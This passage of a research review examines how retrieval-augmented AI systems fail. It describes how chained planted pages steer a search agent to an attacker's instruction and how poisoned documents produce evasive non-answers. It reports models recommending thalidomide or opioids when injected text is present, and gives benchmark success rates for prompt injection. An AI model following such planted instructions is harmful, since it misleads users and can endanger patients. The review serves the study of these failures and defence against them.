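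Choi and colleagues then built an attack out of several documents. Suppose an attacker plants a page saying that income limits now come under a scheme with an invented name, and suggesting a search for that name. Only the attacker's pages contain the name, so they have no competition in the search results. Each page leads to another, and the last contains the instruction. By then the agent has read several pages that agree with one another, and its original question is much earlier in its context. The attack succeeded between 23% and 78% of the time, depending on the model and the question set.

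Much of the attack's success depends on spreading the content across a sequence of documents. When the researchers put the same content into a single document, the success rate on one set of questions fell from 51% to 6% for the reasoning model QwQ, and from 39% to 12% for Qwen2.5. An attack that misses its goal can still leave the user with a wrong answer. When the researchers left out the last document, Qwen2.5 never gave the attacker's answer, but its share of correct answers was still only 24%, compared with 68% without any attack.

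The researchers helped every attack with retrieval by planting five documents for each search the agent made, with the search phrase copied into them. This makes the comparison between attacks fair, but the success rates therefore mainly describe what happens after retrieval. The attacker could also see the agent's searches, which some real services display to their users. In a separate test where the attacker could not see the searches, the attack still succeeded between 23% and 38% of the time on the two reasoning models. All four models had public weights and were old by 2026.

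### Answers that sound helpful and contain nothing

An attacker may only want to stop people from getting an answer. Earlier attacks of this kind made the model refuse, which users and operators notice. In *Beyond Explicit Refusals*, Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) instead planted documents that made the model write fluently about the subject without giving a definite answer, which they call a soft failure.

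Developers deliberately train models to be cautious when sources disagree, and this attack exploits that caution. The planted document describes conflicts or doubts that do not exist. A claimant who asks for the income limit might read that the figure depends on several factors and that official sources differ. She would probably conclude that the rules are complicated, or that the office's website is poor, and might not apply. The answer may contain no plainly false statement, and she has no sign that anyone interfered.

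Zhang and colleagues planted one document per question and used only questions that the system had answered usefully before the attack. The retriever ranked the document in the top five 94% to 100% of the time. The answers were vague in 80% to 98% of cases, depending on the model and the questions, and outright refusals stayed below 15%. One document often affected three to five related questions. Passing more documents to the model did not weaken the effect. On one set of questions, raising the number from 4 to 10 left the rate of vague answers above 90% for two Llama 2 models and increased it from 86% to 92% for Mistral 7B.

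Two features of the test favour the attack. The attacker can question the system repeatedly and improve the document after each reply. The researchers also count successes using the same score that guides these improvements, a language model's rating of how useful an answer is. The competing attacks had not been tuned to that score in this way. Zhang and colleagues' checks against human judgments and other models support the scores, but the main results come from Llama 2 and Mistral 7B, which are well behind current models.

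### Medical advice

In *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice* (*JAMA Network Open*, 2025), Lee, Jun and colleagues simulated conversations between patients and three inexpensive commercial models. They wrote 12 scenarios. In one, the injected text steered a patient with a severe cough towards the opioid oxycodone. In the more dangerous scenarios, the injected text contained invented guidelines or invented summaries of research.

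The models gave the unsafe recommendation in 102 of 108 conversations with an injection (94%) and in 4 of 108 without one. In 75 of the 108 conversations with an injection, the unsafe recommendation persisted two turns later, after the patient had asked about safety. Claude 3 Haiku was the most resistant of the three models and refused each time to recommend thalidomide, a drug that causes severe birth defects, to a pregnant woman.

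The researchers then tried a refined attack in the thalidomide scenario on three leading models of October 2025. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro recommended the drug in five of five runs, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet in four of five. None did so without the injection. These rates are uncertain because each model had only five runs. Even for five successes out of five, the 95% confidence interval extends down to about 48%, assuming the runs were independent.

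For a RAG system, the study's main limitation is that Lee and colleagues inserted the text into the user's own message, as malicious code in the patient's browser could, and did not test retrieval. There is good reason for a model to give more weight to its user's message than to a web page. The study therefore shows that an attacker who reaches the model can make it give lethal advice, but not how often a planted page would have this effect. It also involved no real patients or doctors, who might have questioned the advice.

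Another experiment placed false medical claims in documents like those a hospital's assistant would read. According to Genetic Literacy Project's *AI medical advice* (2026), researchers at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai and elsewhere ran more than a million prompts through nine models and found that the models could repeat false claims from realistic hospital notes. EMARKETER's *ChatGPT Health shows inconsistent safety safeguards in high-risk medical scenarios*, which appears to describe the same study, reports that the models accepted the false information in 32% of the original prompts. One discharge note advised patients with bleeding from an inflamed oesophagus to drink cold milk, and several models did not flag this as unsafe.

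### How the newest models fare

Most of these experiments used models that developers have since replaced several times. Newer models resist planted instructions much better, although the figures showing this come largely from companies with a stake in the results.

*FrontierBreach* is a benchmark from PromptArmor, which sells AI security and benefits if customers take the threat seriously. It gives agents long office tasks, such as analysing a portfolio of bonds, and adds attacks modelled on those the company has found in real products. The attacker's goals include stealing data and installing ransomware. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon did best, with an attack success rate of 2.4%. The rate was 7.6% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, 10.0% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and 91.4% for xAI's Grok 4.5. Each rate has a margin of error of between two and four percentage points, so the order of the models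 near the top is uncertain, but Grok 4.5 clearly did much worse than they did.

Comparisons within this test show rapid progress. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, had a rate of 33.3%, more than four times that of GPT-6 Astra. Grok's rate fell from 91.4% in version 4.5 to 33.3% in version 4.7. Several leading Chinese models had rates between 30% and 51%. An operator who chooses a model for its price may therefore get one that is many times more likely to follow a planted instruction, even if nothing else in the system changes.

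Anthropic also reports results on a benchmark called IPI (indirect prompt injection), which has 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks. Anthropic developed it with the security company Gray Swan, the UK AI Security Institute and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, according to the Japanese technology site TechFeed. The technology news site The Decoder reports that after 15 attempts, attackers had succeeded 2.0% of the time against Claude Opus 5, compared with 5.5% against its predecessor, Opus 4.8. In the system card for the later Mythos 5.1, which describes the model's tests, Anthropic calls the model its most robust so far on this benchmark. Government involvement makes the benchmark more independent than a company's private test, but Anthropic helped build it and published these results for its own models.

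### One model, four success rates

The results for Claude Opus 5 show why rates from different tests cannot be set side by side:

| Test | Attack success rate against Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|
| Browser agent, 129 scenarios | 0% |
| IPI benchmark, 1 attempt | 0.2% |
| IPI benchmark, 15 attempts | 2.0% |
| FrontierBreach, long office tasks | 10.0% |

The number of attempts accounts for the difference between the two IPI results. If an attack works with probability p on each independent attempt, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

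$$1-(1-p)^n$$

With p = 0.2% and n = 15, this gives 3.0%, somewhat more than the 2.0% that Anthropic measured. The difference is much larger for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. According to VentureBeat, attacks on it through a graphical interface succeeded 17.8% of the time at the first attempt. If attempts were independent, at least one of 200 would almost certainly succeed, but the measured success rate after 200 attempts was 78.6%. The attempts were therefore not independent, and about a fifth of attacks still failed after 200 attempts. With the developer's safeguards switched on, the success rate after 200 attempts was 57.1%.

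The setting also affects the results. In a restricted programming environment, Claude Opus 4.6 withstood all 200 attempts without safeguards. Its attack success rate could therefore be accurately reported as 0% or 78.6%, depending on the test conditions.

The choice of attacks also affects the result. A benchmark with a fixed collection of attacks becomes easier as developers learn to defend against them. TechFeed reports that the IPI benchmark replaced an older one on which Claude models had become nearly impossible to attack successfully. PromptArmor looks for attacks that still work on the newest models, which raises its rates. Neither collection is a random sample of what attackers do, so neither rate predicts how often a real system will fail.

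Studies also differ in which questions they include and what they count as a success. *PoisonedRAG* includes questions that the system got wrong before the attack, whereas Zhang and colleagues exclude questions that the system had not answered usefully. Chang and colleagues count the single word "Yes" as a success in one test and stolen keys in another. An operator would worry less about a 90% success rate at producing "Yes" than a 2% success rate at stealing keys.

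Researchers cannot reliably estimate the risk to a current RAG system by multiplying the near-100% retrieval that Chang and colleagues achieved by the 2.0% measured for Opus 5. Anthropic's figure comes from programming, tool use and graphical interfaces, with attacks that nobody had fitted to a retriever. In the Enron test, the words added to help retrieval also seemed to change how often the model followed the planted instructions. To measure the risk, researchers would have to run the optimised texts against the newest models, with a reranker in place and a corpus full of competing pages.

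## Laboratory experiments on outdated documents

Experiments on outdated documents use statements that were once true rather than malicious text. Researchers need to find these statements, the ones that replaced them and, ideally, the date of each change. As in many tests of planted instructions, they usually put the old document directly into the model's context, so most of their results do not measure how often a retriever would return it.

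### Old and new versions of Wikipedia

Ouyang and colleagues built their benchmark, HoH, by using a program to compare monthly copies of Wikipedia from June to November 2024 and find the sentences that had changed. Many edits alter only the wording, so a small language model, trained on sentence pairs that people had checked, selected the factual changes. It was right 96.8% of the time. Another model then wrote a question for each change, with a current answer and an outdated one. The benchmark contains 96,124 questions and a corpus of 219,463 articles in current and old versions.

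A correct answer scores 1, an admission of ignorance 0, and a wrong or misleading answer −1, so the overall score is the share of correct answers minus the share of wrong ones. When Meta's Llama 3.1 70B received one current and one outdated passage, it answered 83.0% of questions correctly and 10.1% wrongly and declined the rest, for a score of about 73. Ordinary accuracy treats wrong answers and refusals alike, but the difference matters to a benefits claimant, who can telephone the benefits office after hearing "I don't know" but may not apply at all after hearing a wrong figure of £1,400.

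The retriever was poor at separating outdated documents from current ones. When it ignored dates, it put an outdated document in the top five for 88% of questions and a current one for 87%. When it gave older documents less weight, these rates fell to 50% and 70%. The adjustment kept out many outdated documents, but it also pushed the current document out of the top five for about one question in six.

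Any extra text can distract a model, so the fairest comparison keeps the number of passages constant. In the table below, the model always received three passages, one of them current. The other two passages were both irrelevant in the first column of scores, while in the remaining columns one was outdated and one was irrelevant.

| Model | No outdated passage | Outdated passage, most similar first | Outdated passage, newest first | Outdated passage, oldest first |
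|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 88.7 | 67.0 | 79.5 | 54.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84.5 | 48.2 | 49.0 | 40.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 73.1 | 34.6 | 6.7 | 52.2 |

Ouyang and colleagues summarise this as a fall of at least 20%. That holds when the passages are in order of similarity, but with the newest passage first, Llama 3.1 70B lost only about 9 points. The same order worked badly for Qwen2.5 7B, whose score fell to −2.8 with five irrelevant passages instead of one, meaning that it gave more wrong answers than right ones. An operator who switches models may therefore have to change the order of the passages too.

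The models did this badly even though the prompt stated the current date, gave the date each passage was last modified, and told them to prefer the most recent information.

When the retriever returned only outdated passages, the models often gave wrong answers with confidence. When it returned neither the current nor the outdated passage, they more often admitted that they did not know. By this scoring, an outdated page is worse than no page at all. (The two groups contain different questions, so some of the gap may come from the questions themselves.)

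The outdated passages in HoH are earlier versions of the same article, and Ouyang and colleagues point out that outdated information on the web is much more varied. HoH is close to the benefits office's situation because the pages with the office's 2024 and 2026 rules are nearly identical. However, the models tested date from 2024.

### Memory against document

A retrieved document can also contradict what a model learned during training. Early experiments on such conflicts used invented errors. In *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) took 1,294 questions on subjects such as drug doses, sports records and news, and changed the answer in the accompanying document by a known amount. When the model had learned the right answer and the document was wrong, GPT-4o repeated the document's error 61% of the time and Claude Opus 31%. The four other models did so between 40% and 63% of the time. When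 the document was right and the model had learned a wrong answer, GPT-4o and Claude Opus both followed the document about 90% of the time.

The models rejected absurd errors in documents more often than plausible ones. Asked for the maximum daily dose of olanzapine for agitation, GPT-4o answered 20 mg from memory, although the reference answer was 30 mg. When given a document that listed 45 mg, it accepted that figure, but when the document listed 300 mg, it answered 20 mg again. Models also adopted a document's answer more often when they had assigned a low probability to their own.

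Both patterns make outdated documents more likely to mislead a model. A superseded figure is usually plausible (£1,400 is only about 10% below £1,550), and a model's memory is probably weakest on facts that changed recently. Wu and colleagues mostly used a single document. When they added four more, GPT-4o and Claude Opus adopted the false figure less often but were also less accurate overall.

### Correct answers that an old document overturns

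Ahmed and colleagues used real errors instead of invented ones. They collected 317 reversals, cases in which a later answer replaced one that had been correct, from dated official sources. Of these, 87 were in medicine, 100 in law, 60 in software and 70 in the policies of online platforms. For example, doctors once routinely gave beta-blockers after a heart attack even to patients whose hearts still pumped normally, but later guidance withdrew or narrowed that advice.

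They first measure how often an outdated document spoils an answer that the model gets right without it:

$$P_m=\frac{1}{|E_m|}\sum_{i\in E_m}\mathbb{1}\big[\hat y_m(q_i,d_i)\neq y_i^{*}\big]$$

Here E_m is the set of questions that model m answers correctly without retrieval, and |E_m| is the number of questions in it. The model then answers each question q_i again with the outdated document d_i in its context. The bracket equals 1 if the new answer differs from the current correct answer y_i*, and 0 otherwise. For example, Qwen2.5 72B answered 55 of the 87 medical questions correctly without retrieval. With the outdated document, 47 of those 55 answers were no longer correct, so P = 47/55, or 85%. The other 32 questions do not count because the model had no correct answer to overturn.

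| Model | Medicine | Law | Software | Platform policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 76% | 62% | 35% | 54% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 85% | 61% | 25% | 41% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66% | 20% | 29% | 42% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 91% | 35% | 17% | 41% |
| GPT-5.5 | 89% | 26% | 11% | 13% |

For the first four models, the prompt included an instruction to follow the document if it conflicted with what the model had learned. This instruction has a large effect. On medical questions with a neutral prompt, which gave only the document's year and recommendation, the rate was 30% for Llama 3.1 8B and 37% for Qwen2.5 7B. Adding the instruction raised these rates to 66% and 75%. For each model, 19 more answers became wrong and none became right. The samples are small, 53 and 51 questions, so the 95% interval for the 30% runs from about 20% to 44%, but the direction is clear. This puts operators in a difficult position,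 because telling a model to rely on its documents is also a common way to discourage hallucination.

When the prompt described the document as the "most current" one, without telling the model to follow it, Qwen2.5 7B's rate rose from 37% to 61%, while Llama 3.1 8B's hardly changed. With some models, a leftover "current income limit" label on the benefits office's 2024 page could therefore make the old figure more persuasive.

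GPT-5.5, released in 2026, answered at least 92% of the questions in every subject correctly without retrieval, yet an outdated document overturned 74 of its 83 correct medical answers (89%). The rates were far lower in other subjects, but they rest on few questions: 12 of 46 answers in law, 2 of 18 in software and 2 of 15 in platform policy. The result shows that a model can answer correctly without retrieval and still switch to a wrong answer when given an outdated document. However, Ahmed and colleagues do not state which prompt they used for this model, so the 89% may reflect an instruction to follow the document.

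The "document" in these tests was a single line with a year and a recommendation, but a real guideline runs to many pages. Its length and references might make the model more likely to accept it, or its details might make the model less likely to. The tests also gave the model only one document, whereas a retriever with K = 5 might also return the current guideline, or four more old ones that agree with each other.

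P also leaves out the questions for which people most need retrieval. A model has probably never learned a small office's income limit, for example, so it has no correct answer in memory that could contradict an outdated page. The danger to the claimant may well be greater than P suggests.

### The same document on two dates

A low P does not prove good judgment, since a model that ignored every document would have a P of zero and would be useless for retrieval. Ahmed and colleagues therefore also measure whether a model stops relying on a document once it has expired. For 50 of the reversals, official sources establish when the old recommendation ceased to apply. The model saw the same old document and the same question twice, once with a date on which the document was valid and once with a later date. Each time it chose between the old answer and the new one. The measure is

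$$G_m=R_m(1)-R_m(0)$$

R_m(1) is the share of cases in which model m gives the old answer while the document is valid, and R_m(0) is the share after it has expired. If a model gives the old answer in 45 of 50 cases before the document expires and in 39 of 50 after (invented figures), then G = R_m(1) − R_m(0) = 0.90 − 0.78 = 0.12. A perfect model has a G of 1, while a model that always follows the document or always ignores it has a G of 0.

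| Model | Dates only | A sentence states when the document stops applying | A small table states it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.06 | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.04 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.12 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.14 | 0.94 | 1.00 |

The models hardly adapted when given only dates. Once the prompt stated when the document stopped applying, Qwen2.5 72B switched correctly on all 50 reversals, whether this was given as a sentence or a table. Llama 3.1 70B switched correctly on 47 with the sentence and all 50 with the table. The small models improved much less.

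The results in the first column cannot fairly be attributed to poor reasoning alone. A date of writing does not show when a recommendation stopped applying, so a model that does not recall the reversal cannot detect it. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a system should give the model the validity period as well as the date of writing. Ahmed and colleagues draw the same conclusion for retrieval, where a reranker that favoured newer documents helped only modestly and depended on accurate dates.

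The choice between two answers also made the task easier than it would be for a real assistant. The new answer was one of the two options, so a model that rejected the old one had only one left. An assistant that learns that the 2024 rule ended in March 2026 can avoid telling the claimant £1,400, but it cannot give her £1,550 without the new rule. But the format also prevented a model from saying that the guidance may have changed, as a careful adviser might. The tests of P did not have this limitation, because the models answered in their own words. A second model graded those answers and agreed with human graders on 92.5% of a sample of 200.

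To see how the question's date affects the answer, the researchers ran the two large models with a date when the document was valid and again with a date when it had expired, keeping everything else the same. They then copied the internal numbers representing the question's date from the first run into the second. This moved Llama 3.1 70B's preference back towards the old answer by 7.82 logits, which multiplies the odds of that answer by about 2,500. Copying the numbers for the document's own date, which was the same in both runs, had almost no effect.

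This result is unsurprising, because replacing the date's numbers at the first layer of a model is nearly the same as typing in the other date. But the components that carry the effect also help with ordinary date comparisons and with checking whether a number exceeds a threshold, so the models seem to use a general ability to compare two values rather than a special mechanism for expired documents. This would explain why they need an explicit end date, since without it they have only one of the two values. The evidence is narrow because it covers at most 20 questions per model, all chosen because the model already switched its answer as expected.

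A model can also recognise that a document is outdated and use it anyway. In a separate test by Ahmed and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B labelled all 87 outdated medical documents as superseded, although it also gave that label to 39 of the 87 current ones. When told to follow the outdated documents, it still failed on 35 of the 53 questions that it could answer on its own. Ouyang and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B gave wrong answers 4% of the time when it correctly identified both the current and the outdated passage, and 36% of the time when it identified the outdated passage but did not recognise the current one as current.

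### Superseded clinical guidelines

If the retriever returns the old and new versions of a rule, the model still has to apply the change correctly. Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, tested this on 1,709 real revisions to clinical guidelines. They gave 14 models the earlier recommendation and evidence from the updated guideline, then checked whether each answer reflected the change, was clinically correct, and included the whole revised recommendation.

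| Model | Reflected the change | Clinically correct | Complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 90.8% | 80.2% | 58.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 94.1% | 84.1% | 59.6% |
| MedGemma 27B (trained for medicine) | 94.1% | 82.6% | 60.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.0% | 91.6% | 77.9% |

GPT-5.6 Sol, the best of the 14, almost always detected that the guidance had changed. But even with the updated evidence, about one in twelve of its answers was clinically incorrect. Typical errors were omitting a condition, misstating how strongly the guideline recommends a treatment, or applying the recommendation to the wrong group of patients. The equivalent in the benefits office would be an assistant that gives the new limit of £1,550 but omits a new condition about savings.

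Two clinicians examined 300 answers, most from the main set and the rest from extra cases that the researchers had selected. They judged 144 incomplete, but only 61 of those clinically incorrect.

Plain repetition of the old advice was much rarer than in the tests by Ahmed and colleagues. Qwen3 4B, a small model, kept outdated content in only 5.9% of its answers. The tests differ in too many ways for a direct comparison, but a likely reason is that the model had both versions and could tell which one was the update. Old content survived most often where a revision modified existing advice. It did so in 10.7% of answers when the strength or certainty of a recommendation had changed, and in 3.0% when the guideline had added something new. Telling the model to prioritize the updated evidence reduced the overall rate from 5.9% to 4.3%, but did not clearly change the share of complete answers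 (58.5% before and 59.3% after).

The main weakness of this study is that GPT-5 extracted the revisions, verified them and graded the answers. When Zeng and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol regrade Qwen3 4B's answers, the gap between noticing a change and applying it fully was almost the same, at 31 percentage points instead of 32. The clinicians were somewhat stricter than GPT-5, judging 52% of the 300 answers they examined to be complete, compared with GPT-5's 57%.

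It is harder to tell which medical studies are outdated than which guidelines are, because an older study may be right where a newer one is wrong. *Contradictions in Context* (Javadi, Mirabi and colleagues, 2025) had five open models answer patients' questions about medicines from research abstracts published between 1975 and 2025. The models received either the five highest-ranked abstracts, chosen mainly for their similarity to the question, or the five that contradicted the others most. The paper reports that contradictory abstracts reduced the overlap in words between the models' answers and official patient leaflets by an average of 18.2%, but its results table shows falls of between 4% and 20%, averaging about 12%. Contradictions cannot explain most of that fall, since overlap also dropped by about 9% with the five least contradictory abstracts. Shared words are also a weak measure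 of medical accuracy, and the experiment did not separate outdated abstracts from those that merely disagreed.

None of these experiments used retracted papers. A retracted paper, like a repealed law, can circulate without the notice that withdrew it. But the paper may never have been sound, in which case it has no validity period for a system to check.

### Documents that do not settle the question

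A retriever can also return pages on the right subject that do not contain the answer. In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) call a context sufficient if its information supports a plausible answer to the question. Contexts that are incomplete, inconclusive or contradictory are insufficient. The definition does not require the answer to be true, because a running system has no known correct answer to check against.

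In the benefits office, the 2024 rule alone would therefore count as sufficient. Both rules together would be insufficient without their dates, because they contradict each other, but sufficient with them. A check for sufficient context could stop the assistant from guessing between two undated figures, but it would let through the single outdated page that misleads the claimant at K = 1. One test question is how many food allergens must appear on labels in the United States. The answer has been nine since sesame joined the list in 2023, but an older page that lists eight would pass the same check.

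Discussions of RAG often cite this work for the claim that insufficient context raises the rate of wrong answers from 10.2% to 66.1%. These figures come from a blog post by two of the researchers, *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2025), and do not appear in the text of the paper. The model is Google's Gemma (Gemma 2 27B in the paper), a fairly small open model from 2024. The two percentages also seem to cover different questions. Gemma gave wrong answers 10.2% of the time without any documents, apparently across a whole question set, and 66.1% of the time on the questions whose documents were insufficient, which may be harder. The figures therefore do not show that adding insufficient documents made Gemma six times as likely to be wrong on the same questions.

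Other results in the paper do support the point that documents make models readier to answer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 84.1% of questions without documents and 52% with them, while Gemini 1.5 Pro went from 100% to 18.6%. For GPT-4o the change was small, from 34.4% to 31.2%. Some of this drop is desirable, since a model that has found the answer should stop declining, but it is a problem when the documents do not contain the answer. On a difficult set of 115 hand-labelled questions, five models gave wrong answers to between 15% and 40% of the questions with insufficient context, and declined between 50% and 73%. Gemma's rate of wrong answers there was 34.6%, about half the figure in the blog post.

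### Robustness when the facts keep changing

Fixed test questions also become outdated, and newer models may have learned the answers in training. In *RARE*, Zeng, Cao and colleagues (2025) therefore built a program that generates new questions whenever the underlying documents change. Their first set has 48,322 questions on company filings, economic surveys and housing-programme reports, mostly from 2024 and 2025. They then altered the documents, either by deleting the answer or by translating the text into another language and back to change its wording.

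The paper defines a robust system as one that keeps giving the right answer if the model already knew it, whatever the retriever returns. If the model did not know it, the system should take the answer from the documents or, if they lack it, say so. By this standard, nine models responded well to altered documents only 36% to 51% of the time, and larger models were not reliably better. Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4.1 mini did worse with the documents that real retrievers returned, although the paper calls altered documents the weakest point for every model.

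The corpus is designed to change, but the researchers never gave the model an older version of a document. A model might notice that an answer has been deleted, whereas an outdated page still contains an answer in the right form and place. Their scores therefore do not show how well a model handles outdated documents.

The definition also raises a difficulty that better models will not remove. When either the model's memory or the document is outdated and the other is right, the model should follow the one that is right, but both cases appear within the model as a disagreement between two answers. In the experiments by Ahmed and colleagues on the 87 medical reversals, most of them recent, Qwen2.5 7B was right from memory 61% of the time and Claude Opus 4.5 87% of the time. Current documents corrected nearly all the mistakes of the six open models that received them, so turning retrieval off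 would leave many mistakes uncorrected.

If a system always followed its documents, and one in five of the documents it retrieved on these subjects were outdated, it would be right 80% of the time. That is clearly better than Qwen2.5 7B does from memory, but worse than Claude Opus 4.5 would do without documents. The better a model already knows a subject, the smaller the share of outdated documents has to be for retrieval to help.

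## Experiments with people who rely on retrieved answers

A wrong income limit harms a claimant only if she or her caseworker acts on it. Researchers measure how readily people act on wrong answers by giving participants a mix of correct and faulty ones and comparing their judgements. Many of these trials have found automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation and disregard information that contradicts it. Researchers first described this bias in aviation, according to the review *Augmentation or erosion*. None of these trials used outdated documents or planted instructions, so their results apply to those cases only by inference.

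### Benefits caseworkers

The trial closest to the benefits office example took place in Los Angeles. Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs in social services*, recruited 125 nonprofit caseworkers, who help people apply for food stamps and other programmes. Each caseworker answered 45 multiple-choice questions about California's rules. A control group of 31 worked without help, and the other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion beside each question. The researchers prepared the suggestions in advance and varied how many were right. No system retrieved anything during the test, although the project grew out of a chatbot by the company Nava that uses RAG and cites its sources.

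| Suggestions shown | Caseworkers' average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 49% |
| 53–73% correct | 57% |
| 80–93% correct | 73% |
| 96–100% correct | 76% |

Even the worst chatbots helped on average, because the questions were difficult. On the hardest ones, caseworkers without help scored 22%, about the same as guessing. But on easy questions, which caseworkers could answer themselves, a wrong suggestion reduced accuracy by two-thirds. In a hypothetical case where 75% of caseworkers would have known the current income limit, only about 25% would still give it after seeing a wrong one.

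The caseworkers also rejected good advice. When every suggestion was correct, they got only 65% of the hardest questions right. Gosciak and colleagues suggest that the caseworkers may have distrusted the chatbot and been unable to tell good advice from bad. The researchers had asked them not to use Google or other tools, so the trial doesn't show how many errors a caseworker with the policy manual at hand would catch.

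### Doctors given wrong advice

People trained in the use of AI can still show automation bias. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial in Pakistan with 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate a model's output. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. About 70% did so, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. For half of the physicians, three of the six recommendations contained deliberately inserted errors. This group's diagnostic score averaged 73.3%, compared with 84.9% for the group with unaltered recommendations. After adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% interval 8.3 to 19.7).

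If these averages cover all six cases and the errors affected only three, the loss on those three was about 28 points. The advice came without sources, so the experiment did not test RAG. But the researchers deliberately chose clinically significant errors, much as an attacker would. The result is therefore a reasonable guide to what could happen once a planted text has changed a model's answer, but not to how often planted texts succeed in changing answers.

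Experience offers some protection. *Augmentation or erosion* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms, with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, which established trust. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
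|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The experiment used no language model or retrieval, but its order of events resembles what happens when a rule changes. A benefits assistant may give the right income limit for two years and earn its users' trust, then still give the old limit on the first day of the new rule.

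In a trial of an image model for lung pathology, *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reported only 12 cases of harm from adopting a wrong prediction in 5,264 observations (0.2%). Harm was rare because the model was wrong in only 120 of those observations, but the pathologists were misled in about one in ten of those 120.

### Gains on average

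Most recent trials find that AI assistance improves decisions overall, though early results were weaker. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial with 50 physicians in which those with access to a language model had a median diagnostic score of 76%, compared with 74% for those without, a difference that was not statistically significant. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a newer trial by Everett and colleagues in which doctors diagnosed better with AI than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave the first opinion or the second.

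Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested a working agentic RAG system in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*. The system searched dermatology guidelines and a textbook and cited the passages behind its answers. Forty-six physicians from 21 countries each answered 16 multiple-choice questions unaided. They then saw the system's answer, judged whether each cited passage supported it, and could revise their own answer. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, as 110 wrong answers became right and 23 right answers became wrong. Some of the gain may have come from thinking again, since no group reconsidered its answers without the system.

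The physicians' judgement of the citations was closely linked to whether they followed the system:

| | At least one citation seemed to support the system's answer | No citation seemed to support it |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, system right: switched to the right answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Physician right, system wrong: kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

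The second row is worrying, but it is based on only 48 decisions. The researchers also did not assign the citations at random. A physician who already found the system's answer convincing may have judged its citations more generously, so the table does not prove that the citations changed anyone's mind.

These figures allow a rough estimate of how often an assistant can be wrong before it does more harm than good. Let a be the share of questions that people answer correctly on their own, r the share of their wrong answers that they correct when the advice is right, and s the share of their right answers that they abandon when the advice is wrong. If the assistant's errors are independent of theirs, its advice lowers their accuracy once its error rate exceeds

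$$e^{*}=\frac{(1-a)\,r}{(1-a)\,r+a\,s}$$

With the trial's overall figures (a = 0.708, r = 0.643, s = 0.354), the limit is 43%. If every answer came with a citation that seemed to support it (r = 0.769, s = 0.652), the limit would drop to 33%. Useful assistants are wrong less often than that, which helps explain why trials find gains on average. Nava's chatbot, for example, got 15% of the caseworkers' questions wrong.

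An outdated page causes errors on the same question every time, so an average gain is little reassurance. At K = 1, the benefits assistant always gets the current income limit wrong, however well it answers other questions.

### Do citations make people trust an answer?

In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) asked 4,927 US adults to rate answers to nine questions, such as how often adults need vaccines. The researchers had collected the answers beforehand from Google's AI Overviews, which draw on search results. Participants who saw reference links rated the answers 0.091 points more trustworthy on a seven-point scale than participants who saw none. The effect is statistically clear but very small.

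Trust was no lower when the references included a bad link (a difference of 0.021 points, well within the margin of error). Li and Aral conclude that even hallucinated references increase trust. But they replaced only one link per answer, with a broken or irrelevant one, and left the text unchanged. Their result is good evidence that people overlook a bad link, but weaker evidence that a citation would make them believe a false claim.

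People do seem to trust an answer less when all its links are irrelevant than when they are relevant. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, had 303 participants put their own questions to ChatGPT. ChatGPT answered without retrieval, and the researchers added links from a separate web search. On a ten-point scale, trust averaged 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. In their statistical model, citations raised trust by 0.39 points, but using links taken at random from other people's questions reduced that gain by 0.27.

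A study of reliance, as distinct from trust, had a more hopeful result. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people difficult factual questions with answers that the researchers had generated in advance using ChatGPT and Perplexity, a search assistant. Clickable sources made participants more likely to accept correct answers and less likely to accept wrong ones. Explanations made them more likely to accept both correct and wrong answers.

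In ordinary use, few people check the sources behind an answer. Participants in the study by Ding and colleagues checked the citations of only 9.8% of the answers that had any, even though moving the mouse over a citation to see its web address counted as a check. Pew Research Center analysed the browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025 and found that they clicked a link inside Google's AI summary in 1% of cases, according to TechSpot's *Google's AI Overviews cut link clicks by almost 50%*. A claimant with money at stake may well check more often than someone making a casual search.

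### Why an outdated source may be harder to notice

Checking a source helps only if it reveals the error. Someone who follows an invented citation finds that the page does not exist or does not contain the claim. But the claimant who opens the outdated 2024 rule finds the same figure there and probably becomes more confident in it. In such cases, the benefit of clickable sources that Kim and colleagues measured could disappear or even reverse.

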